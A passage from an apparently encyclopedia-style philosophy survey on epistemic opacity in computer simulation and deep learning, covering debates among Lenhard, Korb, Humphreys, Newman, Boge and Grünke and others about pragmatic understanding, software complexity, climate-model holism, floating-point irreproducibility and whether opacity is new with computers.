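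Korb accepts much of this but not the new concept of understanding. On his reading, Lenhard holds that the scientist and the simulation together understand, even if the scientist alone has no idea what the program is doing. Korb replies that one could just as easily describe this as a successful simulation whose users do not fully understand the theory behind it. He sees no benefit in changing the language, and the old description is closer to ordinary usage. People want both to understand nature and to engineer things, and he doubts that it helps to conflate the two. Korb is less convincing when he says that the gold wire contradicted the theory behind the simulation. Lenhard's account is more plausible, since the simulation was based on known laws and the wire contradicted only what people expected of gold.

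Lenhard has since stated his claim modestly. In his part of Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker's *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling* (2020), he calls pragmatic understanding a weaker sense of "understanding", which means getting to know a model's behaviour. He does not say that climate modellers should aim for it. He also warns that if philosophers adapted the concept to whatever current methods achieve, "understanding would become trivial".

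The best answer to Korb starts from this weaker sense. Imagine two people with the same climate model. One can only start the program and read the output. The other has adjusted it for years and knows which cloud parameter to change when the simulated tropics come out too dry, and roughly by how much. The simulation is equally successful in both cases, so Korb's description fits both people and leaves out the difference between them, which is called pragmatic understanding. This answer attributes the understanding to the person, so it gives up the idea that the whole system understands. It also does not refute Korb's main point, because the experienced modeller may still be unable to say why the change works.

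Stuart (2025) develops this view in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*. He counts Lenhard among the philosophers who identify pragmatic understanding with abilities, and objects that having an ability is not enough. A person with perfect eyesight can see more than someone with slightly weaker eyes, but does not thereby understand more. A radiologist's ability to spot a tumour in an X-ray is what Stuart calls a skill, because she learned it through practice and exercises it on purpose. On his definition, someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for her goals, and deserves credit for having acquired them. Current AI systems do not qualify, in his view, because they have abilities but cannot deserve credit for them. A laboratory that uses such a system can have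 pragmatic understanding if some of its members have the skills.

Stuart also argues that explaining takes skill, so understanding why something happens often requires pragmatic understanding. One of his own examples shows that people can have pragmatic understanding without understanding why. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly release, were wrong about what combustion is, but they could skilfully produce and measure combustion reactions, and Stuart credits them with pragmatic understanding. Korb would presumably say that this is why the two achievements need different names.

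### Is opacity a fault of construction?

Lenhard and Humphreys both assume that opacity comes with the method. Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, supports his charge of bad engineering with research on software defects. When programmers take shortcuts to get a program running, they incur what software engineers call "technical debt", which leads to errors and maintenance later. Newman cites a study of a large commercial system by Li and colleagues, who found that defects spanning several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within one, and were six to eight times as likely to persist from one release to the next. Newman (2015) adds in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* that a fifth of the components contained 80% of these defects.

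These figures are good evidence that architecture affects how easily people find and repair mistakes. They do not show that anyone can explain the results of a well-built program. A programmer can write the Game of Life in a few dozen clean lines, but this does not make the fate of the R-pentomino easier to foresee. Better code would not have let Landman derive the gold wire from the forces between atoms either.

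Durán and Formanek reply that programmers hide details from one another on purpose. This reply relies on Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute's distinction between neglecting details and hiding them. A scientist who idealises a pendulum neglects friction altogether, whereas hidden details remain in the program at a lower level, so someone who works at a higher level can often open the module and look at them. The reply therefore establishes opacity for a particular person at a particular time, which nobody disputes, not the essential opacity that Humphreys ascribed to computational science.

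Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, give a stronger argument for a limit that good practice cannot remove. The branching instructions that make a program's error rate so hard to estimate can each double the number of paths through it, and typical software has, by their estimate, one two-way branch in every ten lines. A program of 1,000 lines, very short for scientific software, then has 100 branches. If these are independent, there are 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 4 × 10¹³ years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster would barely help, since it could test only ten more branches, or another hundred lines, in the same time.

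Symons and Horner consider several solutions. Programmers can automate the tests, but then somebody has to test the testing software. They can also test only the conditions that matter, ignoring, for example, how an airbag controller behaves above 300 miles an hour, but then they know nothing about how the software behaves outside those conditions. Pacemaker manufacturers deliberately write software with very few paths, because an untested path might kill the patient. This example supports Newman, because it shows that the number of paths depends partly on design.

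Newman thinks it unnecessary to check every path in well-architected software, and he could be right. If the 100 branches are divided among ten modules of ten branches each, and the modules affect one another only through their stated inputs and outputs, a programmer can test each module separately. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests per module and 10,240 in all, instead of 1.3 × 10³⁰. These tests would not cover every possible input, but they would reach every path inside every module. Newman's case therefore depends on whether the parts of a scientific model are separate enough to test this way.

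Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, deny this for climate models. The atmosphere, ocean and cloud modules interact continually during a run, so modellers cannot work out each module's result separately and then combine them. Programmers also add *kludges*, botched pieces of code that make the whole model work at the time but that nobody fully understands. Later parts depend on earlier ones, including the kludges, which makes the old parts hard to replace. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to say how much each module contributes to the whole model's successes and failures. They call this *confirmation holism*, because the evidence then supports or counts against the model only as a whole. They expect different climate models to keep making different forecasts.

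This also changes the position Lenhard took in 2005, when he thought that modellers could probably divide a simulation into acceptable steps. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, gives two reasons why modules lose their independence. One is kludging. He visited a laboratory where chemical engineers were building on commercial software whose code they knew to be poor but could not see. They made up for its flaws by adjusting other parts of their own program, with no theoretical reason for the changes, until the whole ran as expected. Lenhard admits that programmers could in principle avoid kludges, but says that deadlines and costs usually stop them. He and Newman therefore disagree about kludges mainly over how far programmers can be expected to avoid them.

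His other reason, tuning, is harder for Newman to answer. A climate model cannot follow the molecules in a cloud, so modellers represent the uptake of moisture by a parameter that often has no direct physical meaning. They choose its value so that the whole model matches observations, such as the average cloud cover in the tropics. The right value depends on the other parameters and may compensate for mistakes elsewhere in the model. Cleaner code would not help, because programmers have no separate measurement of the moisture parameter to test the module against. Lenhard finds the same pattern in quantum chemistry. Density functional theory replaces the many interacting electrons in a molecule with their average density, and chemists got sufficiently accurate predictions only from versions with many adjustable parameters. Those parameters also make it hard to work out why the predictions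 succeed.

Holism of this kind makes it difficult to trace errors, but climate scientists do trace some. O'Loughlin's *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (2023) describes a case at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States, where a model produced surface temperatures that were too high after modellers gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times with different configurations and identified the production of clouds as the main cause. Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that the cloud module was at fault only in combination with the rest of the model. O'Loughlin replies that they could say this about any diagnosis, which would make their own evidence from climate research irrelevant. He concludes that climate scientists have a tacit but working understanding of their models. These modellers worked much as Landman did to lower the friction,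 by changing things and watching what happened, but they also identified a cause.

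## Is opacity new with computers

Before computers, scientists already relied on instruments, colleagues and laboratory animals whose workings they did not fully know, so it is unclear whether simulation brought anything new. Frigg and Reiss (2009), in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, argued that simulation methods "raise few if any new philosophical problems". They examined four claims from the literature: that simulations create a parallel world where people can experiment, that they demand a new epistemology, that they demand a new account of how models relate to phenomena, and that simulating is a distinct activity between theory and experiment. They judged each claim either wrong or not new. They argued that scientists had always approximated and idealised, and that a computer replaces pencil and paper when an equation has no analytic solution.

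### Humphreys's reply

Humphreys agreed that simulations create no parallel world, but he defended the claims about epistemology and models. His argument from opacity has two premises. The first is that nobody can check every step of a simulation. The second is that before the 1940s, theoretical science had never automated the route from theory to application in a way that put some of its details completely out of human reach. He dated the change to the mid-1940s, when physicists first ran Monte Carlo methods (which calculate with random samples) on electronic computers, and John Mauchly suggested using the ENIAC computer for difference equations as well as routine arithmetic.

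This establishes a new feature of science, but not yet a new philosophical problem. For that, Humphreys relied on the anthropocentric predicament, which he distinguished from the older problem of understanding the world from a human point of view. Frigg and Reiss could accept this history and still answer that people have long had to decide when to rely on a process they cannot check. Humphreys came close to granting this, since he thought that nothing in philosophy is entirely new. He also discussed parallels with computer-assisted proofs, research divided among specialists, and instruments such as radio telescopes, whose output other instruments must process before anyone can see it. He said that the sources of opacity in computational science are "very different" from those in divided research. He seems to have meant that specialists can together account for their joint work, whereas no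 group can reproduce a large computation.

Humphreys's historical premise holds up well. Schliesser, in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, argues that people recognised opacity long before computers. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the number of people who help to supply a day-labourer's goods "exceeds all computation", and William Paley used the same phrase in 1802 about contrivances in nature. But these examples concern a market and nature, while Humphreys's premise concerns the route from a theory to its application. Schliesser's example from the history of computing supports Humphreys. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony organised human computers to produce large mathematical tables. Each of them needed to understand only one step, but a leading mathematician could in principle check the whole process. Charles Babbage modelled his calculating engine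 on this arrangement.

Humphreys was right that people could still check calculations done by hand, but the results could already be hard to explain. During the First World War, Lewis Fry Richardson spent six weeks computing a six-hour weather forecast for one part of Germany, and the result was badly wrong. Although Richardson had done every step himself, Lenhard and Küster (2019) write in *Reproducibility and the Concept of Numerical Solution* that it is still not fully clear whether poor initial data or the way he divided up space and time caused the failure.

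### Instruments, collaborators, experts and animals

Most people who use an instrument do not know its inner workings, although its designers usually do. Sometimes nobody does for a while. Galileo observed Jupiter's moons through a telescope in 1610, a year before Johannes Kepler published a good theory of how its lenses worked. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, describe a modern case from ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN. In 2014 engineers installed a new innermost layer, and the physicists did not know exactly how its material was distributed. They compared collision data from 2015 with simulations to work out where particles had interacted with the layer, and located even the small capacitors mounted on it. This reduced the uncertainty in their measurements of particle tracks. The physicists lacked knowledge of a physical object,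 and they could obtain it by investigating further. But they made the instrument less opaque by relying on a computation that nobody could check in full.

Scientists who work together often lack knowledge that a colleague has. John Hardwig's standard example, from *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), is a physics paper on the lifetime of charmed particles. It had 99 authors, some of whom would not have known how a given number in it was obtained. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, divides such cases by expertise. A scientist depends *opaquely* on a colleague if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's work or assess it thoroughly, and *translucently* if she has that expertise but leaves the work to the colleague. Many real cases fall in between. The opacity that Imbert finds in simulations built by experts from several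 fields comes from opaque dependence, which a large experiment without any simulation would also involve. In all these cases somebody knows each part, and an outsider could learn any one part with enough training.

Even a brilliant scientist can be in this position. Richard Feynman introduced his diagrams for calculating particle interactions without a rigorous justification, and Freeman Dyson then derived them from quantum field theory. Boge and Grünke report that Feynman admitted to a friend that he had never thoroughly understood Dyson's proofs. But Dyson understood them, and any physicist willing to study them could too. Nobody understands a trillion machine operations the way Dyson understood his proofs.

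Experts may also be unable to say how they reach their own judgements. Philosophers often cite chick-sexers, who tell male from female chicks at a glance. The example is somewhat overstated, because many of them learned from diagrams that they later stopped needing. Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) makes the more general point that many brain processes are inaccessible to the person who has them, even though she can track their inputs and outputs. Peter Carruthers also calls minds opaque, but in a different sense. According to a review of his book *The Opacity of Mind*, a person has opaque access to a kind of mental state if she can know about her own states of that kind only by relying on background knowledge. In the cases Schliesser describes, nobody else knows the details of the process either. Neuroscientists may discover how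 such judgements work in general, but no human could follow every neuron's contribution to a single judgement.

A mathematician who checks a proof by hand relies on billions of neurons that she cannot inspect. This is a problem for Humphreys because, if those neurons were epistemically relevant elements, every hand-checked proof would be essentially opaque, and essential opacity would not be new with computers. Humphreys can reply that the neurons carry out the check but are not steps in the proof. He then has to explain why additions inside a processor are epistemically relevant. The best answer is that each addition is a step in deriving the output from the model, while the electrical events in the transistors, like the neurons, only carry out the steps. This fits Durán and Formanek's view that the relevant process is a justification and not a causal sequence.

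Lenhard borrows another comparison from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who pointed to animals used as research models. A pharmacologist who gives a drug to a mouse knows the dose and sees the effect, but much of the physiology in between is unknown to anyone. Biologists can uncover more of it, though it is doubtful that anyone could ever know every relevant detail of a living mouse. Lenhard sees a difference in that a simulation, unlike a mouse, is opaque even though we built it.

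This does go against an old expectation. Giambattista Vico held in 1710 that people can fully know only what they have made. But for thousands of years people had been making things they did not understand. Brewers, for instance, used yeast long before anyone knew that it was alive. Lenhard's remark is more convincing about constructions that consist entirely of explicit rules, such as simulations, where programmers write down every instruction.

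### What simulation might add

Andreas Kaminski, Michael Resch and Uwe Küster argued in a 2018 German paper that one kind of opacity is unique to computer simulation. According to Boge and Grünke's summary, the paper describes three sources of opacity. The *social* source is reliance on other people's work, such as program libraries, and the *technical* source is ignorance of how one's equipment works. Both are common in other research. The third, *mathematical* opacity, arises when scientists cannot see from the equations what their solutions are like, and so have a computer solve them by a process they cannot follow. They then accept the result on external grounds, such as tests of the program, so the answer to a mathematical question, which people usually settle by reasoning alone, depends on experience. Participants at a 2018 workshop in Stuttgart similarly distinguished opacity peculiar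 to computer-intensive methods from social opacity, which affects almost all research, according to *Looking Inside Simulation's Black Box*, a report by HLRS, the supercomputing centre that hosted the workshop.

Boge and Grünke deny that external grounds are new in mathematics. Feynman accepted Dyson's proofs without fully understanding them, and the philosopher Saul Kripke remarked that one can learn a mathematical truth by asking a computing machine or a mathematician. Kaminski and Schneider accept the Feynman case but point out that for some equations there are no experts to ask. They discuss simulated car crashes, in which thin metal parts buckle under a load. How a part buckles depends very sensitively on its material and shape. In the simulation, it also depends on the size of the pieces into which the modellers divide the part and on a setting in the procedure that solves the equations.

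*Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* (Grünke 2022) includes a later version of Grünke's paper with Boge that responds to this example. They argue that a simulation, strictly speaking, runs a different model instead of solving the original equations. Programmers have written this model to preserve selected features of the original, and people can test it. Modellers who know that a setting affects the buckling already have some insight into the program. This is a good reason to think that people can reduce the opacity of a crash simulation. It does not show that this kind of opacity predates computers, because Boge and Grünke have not identified an earlier case in which scientists accepted a mathematical result that no person had derived or could check.

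Lenhard and Küster also hold that a simulation solves something other than the original equations, but they think this causes problems. Besides those equations, a fluid simulation contains a grid, adjustable parameters and often an "artificial viscosity", which John von Neumann and others introduced to counteract errors caused by the grid. One consequence is that the same program may give different results when run twice from the same initial conditions.

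Part of the reason is how computers add. They store most numbers with a limited number of binary digits and round after each operation, so the order of the additions can matter. In the usual 64-bit format,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001,

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

The two results differ by 2⁻⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶. This is usually harmless, but a model that doubled small differences at every step would increase it to 1 after 53 steps. Computers that split a calculation among many processors generally do not add in a fixed order, and different compilers (programs that translate code for the machine) can change the order too. Programmers can force a fixed order, but this slows the calculation. Lenhard and Küster report that clients of a supercomputing centre regularly complain when two runs disagree, and that repeated runs of the same simulated car crash have produced visibly different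 wrecks. A research team investigating the simulated crashes had to stop because the software was proprietary.

The evidence on how serious the problem is is mixed. Lenhard and Küster cite two studies. In one, by Schappals and colleagues, experienced groups got different results from the same standard model of molecular dynamics. In the other, Lejaeghere and colleagues found that different programs for density functional theory agreed statistically. Researchers at RPTU, a German university, use this looser standard and ask whether identical theoretical models give statistically identical results when people implement them differently.

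Irreproducibility and opacity are different problems. Numerical analysts know exactly why the two sums above differ, and a perfectly repeatable run can be just as hard to follow. The problems are connected because scientists who see different wrecks may be unable to say which difference in the additions produced them. Human computers also rounded, and they too would have got different totals by adding in different orders. With machines, the scale has changed, and nobody normally records the order in which the additions were performed.

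### Opacity to any possible knower

On the accounts considered so far, simulations are opaque because of human limitations. Philosophers have blamed a person's lack of skill, her failure to follow good practice or, in Humphreys's case, her nature. Alvarado holds that these explanations don't cover every case, and he calls the remaining cases "agent-neutral" and "agent-independent". If he is right, a cleverer or better trained person would find them just as opaque.

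Boge and Grünke give a way to test this claim. Let R mean that a piece of information i about the process p is epistemically relevant to the person X at time t, and let K mean that X knows it at t. Without a clause about X's nature, which they include, their definitions are

- opaque: ∃i (R ∧ ¬K), for a given X and t;
- essentially opaque: ∀t ∃i (R ∧ ¬K), for a given X;
- fundamentally opaque: ∀X ∀t ∃i (R ∧ ¬K).

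In words, X never knows everything relevant about an essentially opaque process, and nobody ever knows everything relevant about a fundamentally opaque one. The second formula replaces Humphreys's "impossible" with "at no time", so it also covers a short program that X could read but never does, which Humphreys did not intend.

Boge and Grünke's test case is a being like the one Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, with human abilities vastly extended. Such a being could work through every step of a simulation, so simulations are not fundamentally opaque. Their candidate for fundamental opacity is the exact velocities that particles have in the version of quantum theory that goes back to David Bohm, because no experiment could reveal them. Alvarado could answer that Laplace's being is too powerful to be a useful standard. No physically possible machine could test the 2¹⁰⁰ paths through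 Symons and Horner's program, so that obstacle is not unique to humans. But it still depends on a limitation of the tester, namely its speed.

### Particle physics and deep learning

Boge and Grünke apply these ideas to ATLAS, whose physicists simulate a proton collision, the particles that emerge from it and the detector's response. The program can have about a million lines of code, which may grow to a hundred million when a compiler translates them for the machine. Boge and Grünke attribute its opacity to complexity and think physicists have overcome much of it. Each part derives from a physical model, the programmers have written extensive comments, and automatic tests check the parts separately and together. Physicists also know of some interactions between the parts. For example, two stages of the simulation can produce the same final particles, so the program rejects some events to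 avoid counting them twice.

They find a different opacity in deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained a network on 2.6 million simulated collisions to pick out those involving a hypothetical heavy particle. It had five hidden layers of 300 units each, which gives 300⁵, or about 2.4 × 10¹², paths through them. Given only basic measurements such as momenta, it did better than shallower networks that were also given quantities physicists had worked out for the task. Physicists tune a simulation themselves, but a training algorithm adjusts a network's weights without their intervention, and the finished network contains no record of those adjustments. Laplace's being could recompute the training, so this opacity is not fundamental either.

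Physicists also want to know which features of the collisions the network uses. Spencer Chang and colleagues tested this by removing information about one variable at a time from the data. In one test, removing the mass of the particles reduced the network to guessing, which showed that it had relied on mass. But the researchers had simulated the data and already knew the right answer. With an unexpected signal in real data, they might not know which variables to try, and there is no known procedure for getting from a network's output to the physics behind it. Boge and Grünke call this *model-opacity* and suspect that it may be fundamental.

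They nevertheless conclude that none of these opacities is unique to computers. A network is an instrument whose workings people only partly know, like the new layer of the ATLAS detector. Model-opacity resembles the situation after 1885, when Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines that nobody could explain until the early quantum theory. The comparison with Balmer is only partly successful, because physicists in 1885 had a one-line formula and could see exactly what needed explaining. A network that detects an unknown pattern may provide neither an explanation nor a readable description of it.

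In *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022), Boge separates opacity about *how* a network learned from opacity about *what* it learned. He argues that trained networks predict but do not explain, and that the automated process that produces them is opaque in a unique way. Scientists might then discover phenomena that they lack the concepts to understand. This rarely happens with a simulation, because scientists wrote its equations and know what the variables stand for.

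Inkeri Koskinen finds another difference in how scientists cope with opacity. Many philosophers hold that a scientist who relies on a colleague's work without being able to assess it must *trust* her, not merely expect her to be right, and that only someone who can answer for her actions can properly be trusted. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024), Koskinen argues that this view fails for essentially opaque AI tools, which cannot answer for what they do. Scientists could instead trust the makers of an ordinary instrument, who can vouch for how it works, but the developers of a deep network can vouch only for its training and test results. Computational reliabilists would reply that good enough evidence of reliability makes trust unnecessary. If so, scientists could presumably rely on a colleague in the same way, and the view Koskinen starts from would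 be wrong about people too.

### How the answer depends on the definition

By Humphreys's basic definition, opacity is as old as science, because a process is opaque to anyone who does not know all of its relevant elements. Essential opacity is probably just as old if every relevant detail of a mouse or of an expert's brain counts as an element. Simulation is the first case only if Humphreys limits the claim to the route from a theory to its application, as his historical premise does.

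Durán and Formanek's reading includes a similar limit. A telescope or a mouse is not an argument, so it has no steps to survey, and Hardwig's physicists could divide the checking among themselves. Computers were the first to produce justifications too long for any feasible group to check. This is the best support for Humphreys's claim, but the novelty applies to computing in general, because the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem has the same property.

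Beisbart's definition lets us compare how opaque different methods are, regardless of whether a person or a machine does the calculating. Richardson's failed forecast was hard to explain even though he calculated it by hand. But few people attempted such calculations before computers, so the new development on this definition is that science routinely relies on a method whose typical results are this hard to explain.
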